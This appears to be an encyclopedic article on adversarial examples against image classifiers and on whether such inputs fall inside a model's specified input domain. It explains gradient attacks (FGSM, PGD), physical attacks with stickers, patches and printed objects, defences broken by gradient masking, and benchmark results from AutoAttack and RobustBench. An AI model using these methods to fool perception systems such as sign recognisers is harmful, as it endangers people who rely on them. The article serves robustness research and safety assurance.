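# Adversarial and natural adversarial examples inside a model's declared input domain

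## Classifiers, input specifications and what engineers expect of them

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err, although the correct answer is clear to people. A natural adversarial example is an unmodified real image, just as clear to people, selected because models misclassify it. A model's input specification is the written description of the inputs it is meant to handle, and its input domain is the set of all inputs that satisfy that description. Both kinds of example can fall inside the domain. Errors there deserve separate study because engineers ordinarily use an input specification to decide when they can rely on a component. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, so the background begins with them.

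### What an image classifier computes

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small labelled pictures that researchers have long used as a test bed. Its images are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives the order as 1,024 values for red, row by row, then as many for green and for blue. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, which developers usually crop to 224 by 224 pixels, as *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes. That makes 150,528 numbers per image. These sizes matter because an attacker might change any of the numbers.

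A classifier is a function from such a list to a probability for each class. For CIFAR-10 there are ten classes, among them airplane, cat, frog and truck. The function is a neural network: a chain of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies some simple operation, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer produces ten scores $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, and a formula called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

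$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_{10}}}$$

Higham and Higham's *Deep Learning* (2018) works through a network of this shape for CIFAR-10. The class with the largest $p_i$ is the classifier's answer, and that $p_i$ is its confidence. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive confidence in wrong answers among the known weaknesses of deep networks, so a confidence of 0.99 may not mean a 99% chance of being right.

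Developers start with random weights, run the network on a training set of labelled images, and adjust the weights in many small steps to lower the average of $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$, where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability the network gives to the true label. They keep a separate test set out of this process. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network classifies correctly. Krizhevsky reports an early network with 11% test error, or 89% clean accuracy, and later networks do far better.

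The networks are large. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with 60 million adjustable numbers to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and that network is small by the standards of 2026.

### A precondition and a promise

In conventional software, an input specification gives the conditions under which the program's author promises a certain behaviour. The classic formulation is in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), which introduced the notation $P\{Q\}R$. It means that if the precondition $P$ is true before the program $Q$ starts, then the promised result $R$ will be true when it finishes.

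Hoare's example is a program that divides $x$ by $y$, both non-negative whole numbers, by repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder $r$ to $x$ and a quotient $q$ to 0. While $y \le r$, it subtracts $y$ from $r$ and adds 1 to $q$. When the program ends, $x = r + y \times q$ and $r$ is smaller than $y$. Reading the program is enough to show this. The equation is true at the start, when $r$ is $x$ and $q$ is 0. Each pass takes one $y$ out of $r$ and puts one $y$ back through $q$, so the equation stays true. The loop can stop only when $r$ is smaller than $y$. This argument covers every pair of numbers, including those nobody will ever try.

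The example also shows what a precondition is for. In Hoare's notation, $R$ is guaranteed only if the program finishes, and if $y$ is 0 the program keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes. A programmer who wants to guarantee an answer has to include $y > 0$ in $P$.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, recast the same idea in commercial terms, using the example of a Paris courier. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs; the courier must deliver it within four hours. The courier owes nothing to a customer with a 6-kilogram parcel. Once a customer has met the listed terms, the courier must deliver and may not add further terms, a principle Meyer calls the No Hidden Clauses rule. When software produces a wrong result, the bug is in the program that supplied the input if that input broke the precondition,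 and in the component if it didn't.

Testers put all their effort into inputs that satisfy a program's precondition, because the program is guaranteed to work only on those. For example, binary search, a fast way to find an item in a list, works only on sorted lists, so *Input Partitioning*, from the SWEN90006 course notes, says there is little point in testing it on unsorted ones.

### Why a few tests per category can suffice for written code

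Most programmers never prove anything about their programs. As Hoare conceded, they try a reasonably wide variety of cases and, once those work, believe that the program will always work. For hand-written code, there is a decent argument for this belief, even though the untried inputs vastly outnumber the tried ones.

In *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, Ostrand and Balcer (1988) make the argument with a program that sorts lists. The tester divides the possible inputs into categories, for instance lists of length 0, of length 1, of 2 to 100 items, and of more than 100. One test represents each category, on the assumption that a correct result for one member gives confidence in the rest. The tester can examine this assumption by reading the code. If the code allocates memory in blocks of 256 items, the tester has reason to suspect trouble near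 that length and can add separate tests for lists shorter than 256, of exactly 256 and longer than 256. Without such a boundary, lists of 57 and 58 items go through the same instructions in the same way, and it would be odd for only one to come out sorted.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) points out that a successful test of one member of a category shows that the rest work only if the category is homogeneous, meaning that its members all succeed or all fail. When a tested program fails in the field, some category was not homogeneous, and the tester happened to pick a member that worked. The tester can always redraw the categories around a failure, but only after it happens. Knowing in advance that the categories are homogeneous requires knowing so much about the program that one practically has a proof of its correctness. Hamlet and Taylor still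 thought testing by category essential for finding bugs, but they argued that a run of successes is little evidence about untried inputs unless there is some independent reason to think that the program treats them like the tested ones.

Reading conventional code supplies at least part of that reason, but reading a trained network's code does not. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two by origin. Engineers specify and program a conventional function, whereas a learning algorithm infers a learned one from data. An image classifier's code is short and runs the same instructions on every picture. It has no line for signs in shade or signs seen from the left, so a tester who grouped images by the instructions they trigger would put them all in one category.

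The network's weights don't identify the missing categories. Units inside the network switch on for some images and off for others, which is a kind of branching. But even the 2012 network has hundreds of thousands of units, and nothing in the weights shows which pattern of switching corresponds to shaded signs or guarantees that all shaded signs share one. Dario and colleagues make a related point about safety monitors, which are programs that track a system as it runs. They say that rules stated in terms of neuron values are opaque and give a safety engineer little information.

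This gap affects the rest of the system. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) consider a cruise control that uses cameras to keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. Everything except the camera module is classical engineering, and engineers could calculate which situations the car can safely handle if that module came with error bounds, but it doesn't. Miao and colleagues note that unit tests, modular design and reasoning in which one component's guarantee serves as the next one's assumption all depend on specifications. Their remedy is to estimate from data how far the true situation may differ from the module's output, and to control the car as if the riskiest possibility in that range were true. In simulation, this preserved safety in 33 of 45 scenarios that had previously ended in a violation. They think the other 12 may have failed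 because the estimated bounds did not always contain the true situation, which is the usual risk with bounds estimated from data.

### The operational design domain

Engineers who put learned models into vehicles and aircraft write input specifications, which can take several forms. A format specification might require 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, while a content specification restricts what the picture shows. In CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky explains, "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" means only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. A photograph of a pickup can therefore meet the format specification but have no correct label, and a CIFAR-10 classifier will still return ten probabilities that sum to one.

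The third form, usually called the operational design domain, describes the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as road type, weather and time of day. The term comes from the car industry, and Europe's aviation regulator has adapted it for learned components. Kaakai and colleagues describe such a domain as a list of parameters with permitted ranges. In their example, the domain of a learned component used during take-off covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or the description is incomplete.

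Domain specifications often have gaps. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that experts usually write the domain early in development, and that while the range of a single parameter may be obvious, how parameters depend on one another can be almost impossible to state beforehand. Even so, many of the assumptions in a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) depend on the design domain, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains, though safety standards also require much else.

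The running example is a sign recogniser for cars. Its makers specify it for undamaged stop signs within 50 metres, in daylight and dry weather. They promise that it will label such a sign a stop sign. In Hoare's notation, $P$ is the description of these inputs, $Q$ is the network and $R$ is the correct label.

$P$ has the same form as the condition in the courier's contract, but it is harder to check. Anyone can weigh a parcel, and a program can check that $y > 0$. The recogniser receives only an array of numbers, and nobody knows how to write down, as a condition on 150,528 pixel values, that they show an undamaged stop sign. An engineer who could write that condition would already have a sign recogniser without training one. Dario and colleagues similarly say of learned components in general that developers mostly turn to learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. People can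 still judge whether a photograph fits the description, and a car can check some of the conditions by other means, such as a clock or a rain sensor, so the input domain has a meaning even though its boundary is hard to compute.

### Which inputs are allowed and which ones occur

The input domain settles which images are allowed. How often each of them turns up in use is a separate matter, the operating distribution, which software engineers also call the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) combines the two in a formula for the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. Since there are finitely many pixel arrays, one can write it as a sum:

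$$\lambda = \sum_{x \in X} \text{Op}(x) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is misclassified}]$$

Here $X$ is the input domain, $\text{Op}(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is the next input, and the last factor is 1 if the model errs on $x$ and 0 otherwise.

Two deployments of the same network can share $X$ and have very different values of $\lambda$. Suppose the sign recogniser errs on one image in ten when the sign is 40 to 50 metres away, and on one in a thousand when it is nearer. In a dense city, where parked vans hide most signs until the car is close, perhaps 5% of the images are taken from 40 to 50 metres, and the overall error rate is about 0.6%. On open country roads the share might be 60%, which raises the error rate to about 6%.

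A test result therefore carries over to use only if the test set contains each kind of image in roughly the proportion found in use. CIFAR-10's test set contains exactly 1,000 images of each class, a balance that doesn't match any real setting. Even with a representative sample, a tester needs about 30,000 independent images from the operating distribution, all classified correctly, to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000.

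A low $\lambda$ is compatible with a great many failing inputs. An image that would turn up once in a billion years adds almost nothing to the sum, but it still belongs to the domain, and the makers' promise covers it. Someone who chooses an image deliberately is not sampling from the operating distribution.

The sign recogniser's specification requires every input to show an undamaged stop sign, in daylight, in dry weather, within 50 metres. Its makers may have a high clean accuracy, passed tests for every category they could think of, and a customer who keeps strictly to the specification. Researchers have nonetheless found classifier errors on images with changes too small to see, on real objects with added patterns, and on unaltered photographs. What can one conclude about the recogniser's outputs if every input meets the specification?

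## When a misclassified input counts as inside the domain

Whether a misclassified input counts as inside the domain depends on what it takes to meet the specification. On the loosest reading, an input only needs the correct format, so the sign recogniser's domain would include every possible pixel array. On a stricter reading, it also needs the correct content, so the array must be a picture of a stop sign that fits the makers' description. An even stricter reading might include only typical inputs, those of a kind that occurs reasonably often in the operating distribution. The makers' promise follows the content reading, since their specification describes content and sets no minimum frequency.

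Typicality is a hard standard to apply because any particular photograph is improbable, and a camera will hardly ever record exactly the same pixels twice. For this reason, Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, remark that "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to individual images. Typicality also depends on whether there is an attacker. If someone is attacking the cars in a city, the attacker's images belong to the operating distribution there. The table below assumes there is no attacker. Its first four rows concern the sign recogniser, and the last concerns a classifier specified for photographs of animals.

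| Input | Correct format? | Correct content? | Typical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with invisible pixel noise | Yes | Yes, going by what it shows | No |
| Stop sign with stickers | Yes | Only if "undamaged" allows stickers | Stickers are; this arrangement isn't |
| Undamaged stop sign with a printed patch on the wall beside it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Odd but unedited photograph of a stop sign | Yes | Yes | Rare, but it happens |
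| Pure noise that a model calls a cat | Yes | No | No |

The word "undamaged" was probably meant to exclude rust and dents, and it doesn't settle whether stickers count as damage. The input with the patch is more clearly inside the domain, because the specification places no condition on the wall.

A network can confidently classify noise as an object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random pixels, mutated them repeatedly, and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence. For 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, this produced images resembling television static that a network much like AlexNet (2012) labelled with at least 99% confidence. These errors fall inside the declared domain if the model's maker specified only an input format, but not if the maker specified photographs of animals.

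Misclassified inputs outside the domain may still be informative about inputs inside it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures how far random noise and photographs of things other than trucks lie from the images that a model calls a truck. Across many models, the two distances rise and fall together, and the photographs are slightly closer. So if a small change is enough to make a model classify noise as a truck, a small change is usually enough for a photograph of something else too.

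### Competing definitions of an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for images with imperceptibly small changes. Given an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

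The last condition specifies the input's format, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. No part of the formula restricts the image's content. Szegedy and colleagues instead assumed that so small a change cannot turn one kind of object into another. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this definition, starting from a real example and a small, well-crafted perturbation.

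Goodfellow et al. defined adversarial examples more broadly in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), as any inputs that an attacker deliberately crafts to make a model err. This definition doesn't require a small change or an original image, so it covers stickers, patches, and static that a model classifies as a cat. It excludes natural adversarial examples because no attacker designed them.

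Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted this broader definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and distinguished several rules for what the attacker may supply. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect. A looser rule allows visible changes as long as the content survives. For example, a pirate might crop a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter. Other attackers need no starting image. Some must produce an input that looks real, and others must produce one with particular content, such as a spammer whose message must still advertise a product. A thief trying to get past a stolen phone's face recognition can show it anything.

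If the sign recogniser's domain is specified by content, it includes any image of an undamaged stop sign in the stated conditions, however the attacker produced it. Research on invisible noise covers only a small part of that range. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable. They point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can simply knock it over, which takes no expertise and always works. But a knocked-over sign is hardly undamaged, so this attack doesn't test whether the recogniser meets its specification, even though it endangers passengers.

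In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that limits valid attacks almost solely by what the image shows. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers see the model's code and weights and may submit any image. They win if every human judge agrees that the image is unambiguously a bird and the model answers "bicycle", or the other way round. A single confident mistake counts as a break. The model can abstain on any attack image without penalty, but it must correctly label 80% of a set of ordinary photographs. Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, credits the contest with popularising definitions based on whether an image keeps its meaning instead of whether the change is imperceptible.

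### Who decides the correct label

A classifier can be wrong only if the correct label comes from somewhere other than the classifier. With invisible noise, researchers let the altered image inherit the label of the original. This becomes risky as changes grow. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give the example of a handwritten 5 that an attacker alters until it really is a 6. A model that then answers "6" has made no mistake. They therefore require an altered image $\tilde{x}$ with original label $y$ to satisfy

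$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of labels given images. The model must have dropped a label that is still the most probable one.

Inheriting the original image's label can also hide errors. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed images drastically while keeping the model's answer the same. If the object is no longer in the image, scoring against the inherited label would count a wrong answer as correct.

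Nobody knows $p$ for photographs, so researchers need a substitute. One option is to use images whose labels a program can compute. Kindermans and Staats used drawings of curves, labelled by whether the curve crosses itself, and recomputed the label after altering a curve. The other option is to ask people, but some photographs have no single right answer. Kindermans and Staats mention an ImageNet picture that prominently features both a dog and a pile of cherries. Brown and colleagues discard every image on which the judges disagree, which makes errors hard to dispute but also limits the domain to clear cases. By contrast, the sign recogniser's makers promised a correct answer for every sign up to 50 metres away, including those that some people would misread.

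### Whether altered images still pass as real

An altered image can keep its label and still look doctored, and a customer might reasonably object that the specification was not meant to cover doctored photographs. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell that an image has been altered. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered image that people give the same label as the original, that the model gives a different label, and that people rate, on average, within a tolerance $\Delta$ of their average realism rating for real images.

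The study applied six published attacks to 2,966 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, which generate images. After screening for colour blindness, comprehension and attention, 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

Fazlija and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the two averages differ by less than 0.2 points. An ordinary significance test would have been unsuitable, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

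| Attack | Method | Share of photographs on which it fooled the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

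All six attacks failed this test. Even AdvPP left a gap of 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance, and it fooled the network on only 8% of the photographs. Natural Color Fool fooled the network most often, but people found its images the least convincing. Automatic measures of image quality could not replace the raters, since their combined ranking put Natural Color Fool first.

These ratings don't show that the altered images are outside the domain. The raters looked for signs of editing and did not say what the pictures showed, and a lizard with garish red patches may still be clearly recognizable as a lizard. Genuine photographs averaged only about 0.6 to 1.0 out of 2, so a rule that excluded whatever looked suspicious would exclude some of them too. The network was also hard to attack because its developers had trained it to resist small changes, which probably forced the attacks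 to make more visible ones. Even small changes can sometimes be noticed. Jabary cites an experiment in which people detected them with 85.4% accuracy.

### On and off the manifold

Many researchers treat the question geometrically. A photograph of a stop sign depends on a modest number of factors, such as the positions of the camera and sun and the tilt of the sign. If one of these changes slightly, so does the picture. The possible pictures therefore form something like a thin curved sheet, called the data manifold, within the vast space of pixel arrays. Most small changes to the pixels give arrays off this sheet, which no arrangement of sign, sun and camera would produce. An adversarial example is on-manifold if it lies on the sheet and off-manifold otherwise.

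Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, consisting of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, rotated, sheared and scaled by known amounts. When they attacked the pixels in the usual way, the point on the manifold nearest to each resulting image was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image off the manifold nearly at right angles. They also found errors on the manifold by adjusting the shifts and rotations instead of the pixels, though this was harder. More training data reduced these errors along with ordinary test error, but barely affected the success of pixel attacks. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors.

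Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million drawings made from curves, and it classified new drawings with 98.75% accuracy. A pixel attack that is very hard to see cut this to 12.86%. When they kept the attack on the manifold by changing the curve itself, accuracy stayed at 94.8%, and many of the remaining errors were on drawings that people would also find difficult. If photographs behaved the same way, a specification limited to the manifold would exclude most adversarial examples, and enough training data would prevent most of the rest.

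Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that the question is open for photographs, because lenses distort and compression leaves artefacts, so nobody can say exactly where the data manifold ends. In Go, by contrast, the rules determine which positions are legal. The view that adversarial examples lie off the manifold remains common, and *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses it to explain why examples made against one model often fail against another. But *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. That paper approximated the manifold, partly with an image generator, whose images can stray from the true manifold.

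Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, avoided that problem with computer graphics. They trained networks on half a million rendered images of objects from 11 categories, with cameras and lights placed at random within fixed ranges. Then they took correctly classified images and searched for errors by moving only the camera or only the lights, within the same ranges. For ResNet18, a standard network, they found an error near 71% of these images by moving the camera an average of 1.83% of its range, and near 42% by moving the lights. The correct label is known because the object never changes, although a person might struggle to recognize it from some of the angles.

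This result and the one with curves came from very different networks, so they may not conflict as flatly as they appear to. ResNet18's clean accuracy on the rendered objects was only 75%, so there were many ordinary errors to find, which fits what Stutz and colleagues concluded. Another of Madan and colleagues' experiments fits less well, because it shows that high clean accuracy doesn't guarantee that on-manifold errors are scarce. They trained networks to separate points from two non-overlapping ranges of numbers, a task that a simple decision tree can do. Until the training sets became very large, networks with over 99% accuracy still had an error within the permitted ranges near practically every point they classified correctly.

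*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out that an image can lie on the manifold of natural photographs and still be outside a given model's domain. For example, CIFAR-10 leaves out pickup trucks, so a photograph of one is outside the domain of a model trained on that dataset.

### Noise that no camera recorded

The sign recogniser's makers could object that they built it to process images from a camera. An image file with added noise is no longer what the camera recorded, and the makers can specify that every input must come unaltered from the car's own camera. In Meyer's terms, whoever tampers with the file has then broken the customer's side of the contract.

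Early measurements support this objection. On one small network for handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations caused an error every time, while random noise well over one and a half times as strong caused none. A camera's own noise will practically never produce such a perturbation by accident. However, the new clause excludes the image because of its history. Sensor noise varies randomly from pixel to pixel, so the camera could in principle record the same array, and the network would still misclassify it. Inspecting the image therefore cannot establish that the clause holds. An engineer who relies on the clause has to secure the connection between camera and computer.

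The objection doesn't apply to unedited photographs. It doesn't apply to physical objects either, because light from a sticker or a patch reaches the lens like any other light. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. A classifier mislabeled both in photographs from a wide range of viewpoints. Added noise can also survive being photographed. OpenAI's post shows a perturbed picture of a washer, printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone, that a classifier labels a safe. The makers could rule out stickers by defining "undamaged", but to rule out the patch on the wall, they would have to specify everything else that may appear in the scene.

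## Imperceptible perturbations: how they are found and how well models resist them

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network err. Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and asks whether any change that small will do. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a classifier $f$ and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ such that

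$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values, which are rescaled as before. The threat model specifies the value of $\varepsilon$, the norm used to measure $\delta$, and what the attacker knows. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights.

Two common norms serve as rough substitutes for "too small to notice". The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so an attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in an image at once, each by at most 8 levels out of 255. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the perturbation, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$, which lets an attacker concentrate the change. With the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could shift one number by half its range, or all 3,072 by about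 2.3 levels each.

### Following the gradient

An attacker can find such a perturbation with the same calculus that trains the network. During training, the developer computes how the loss, $L = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$, responds to a small change in each weight, and shifts the weights to lower it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which lists how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value, and uses it to shift the pixels to raise the loss.

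Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The attacker raises each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ where the gradient is positive and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ where the gradient is negative. The gradient's size doesn't matter, because an L∞ constraint allows every pixel to change by the full $\varepsilon$. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. One early network misclassified 89.4% of the images produced by this method, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

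*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. Making the budget sixteen times larger hardly helped the attack, probably because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and one long step goes beyond that region.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write a step as

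$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L)\right)$$

The attack starts from a random $\delta^0$ within the budget. The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and the projection sets any value that exceeds the limit back to the limit. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. The value may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and its gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 127. A second step in the same direction would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. The value may decrease later if changes to other pixels reverse the sign of its gradient.

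### Why random noise misses these errors

Adding random noise to test images fails to find the same errors, and a simple model shows why. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) recounts an argument by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy about a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w \cdot x$. Adding $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Within an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, the change is largest when $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(w)$, because every term then has the same sign.

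Take an ImageNet picture with its 150,528 numbers, let every weight be either $+m$ or $-m$, and set $\varepsilon$ to 4/255. The worst-case change in the score is

$$150{,}528 \times m \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 2{,}361\,m$$

If the tester instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the terms cancel. The typical change grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times m \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 6\,m$$

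Suppose the correct class is ahead by $100m$. An attacker who moves each number by a single level, a quarter of the budget, shifts the score by about $590m$, which is enough to change the answer. Random noise that uses the whole budget would have to shift the score by more than 16 times its typical amount to do the same, and the chance of that is less than one in $10^{58}$. No feasible amount of random testing would reveal the problem, even though the failing image is closer to the original than any of the noisy images that passed.

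Real networks are not weighted sums, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they behave less linearly along the direction of the gradient-sign attack than along a random direction. This contradicts the idea that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. The weighted-sum example therefore doesn't settle why networks have these errors, but its lesson about testing still applies, as Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with random noise showed.

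### Broken defences and a standard test

Directed searches can miss errors too, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that a model is robust. After 2014, researchers repeatedly broke defences that other groups had published with impressive results.

Many of these defences interfered with the gradient without removing the errors. Suppose a developer puts a rounding step in front of the network. Tiny changes to the input rarely change the rounded output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The images that the network misclassifies still exist, and an attacker can find them by treating the rounding step as a smooth function when computing the gradient, or by using a search that needs no gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem, often called gradient masking, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and broke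 most of the recent defences they examined. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke another set of defences.

The same year, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which became the standard test. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correctly classified only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the attacks. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third looks for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the model's outputs but not its gradient. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so developers can't make their defence look good by choosing settings that weaken the attacks.

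Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case. In eight cases the drop exceeded 30 percentage points. Measured robustness still depends on the choice of attack in newer work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a robust accuracy for one training method of 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

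RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results and the best known robust accuracy, which falls whenever somebody finds a stronger attack. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 are near the bottom of its CIFAR-10 table, with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. AutoAttack sometimes overstates robustness. It measured 18.5% robust accuracy for k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that switches off all but the strongest signals in a layer, but more persistent attacks, including 30 restarts of Square Attack, reduced this to 7.4%.

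### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training has held up better than the other defences. The developer chooses the weights $\theta$ to make the worst case within the budget as good as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacker's images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it by running a few steps of PGD against the current weights for each batch of training images. They then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. They have to recompute the perturbations for every batch because a perturbation that fooled the model before an update may not fool it afterward. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten PGD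 steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Approximations that need less compute can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports results for networks trained against the one-step gradient-sign attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their accuracy was 74.61% on clean inputs but 0.00% under AutoAttack. A developer who tested such a network only with the attack used in training could easily think it robust.

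### The best results on small images

An ordinary network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, but its robust accuracy is 0.0% when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. AutoAttack found a misclassified input within that limit of practically every image. The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 reached a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the best networks now reach about 74%.

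Which model is most robust on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds a filtering step to Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training. An attack that replaces this step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without the step. MeanSparse's other entries show the same pattern. In RobustBench's results for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the step appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but an attack tailored to it lowered the figure to 42.25%. The filtering step seems to have hindered AutoAttack without making the network more robust. RobustBench therefore ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10, as does *Sensitivity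 as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

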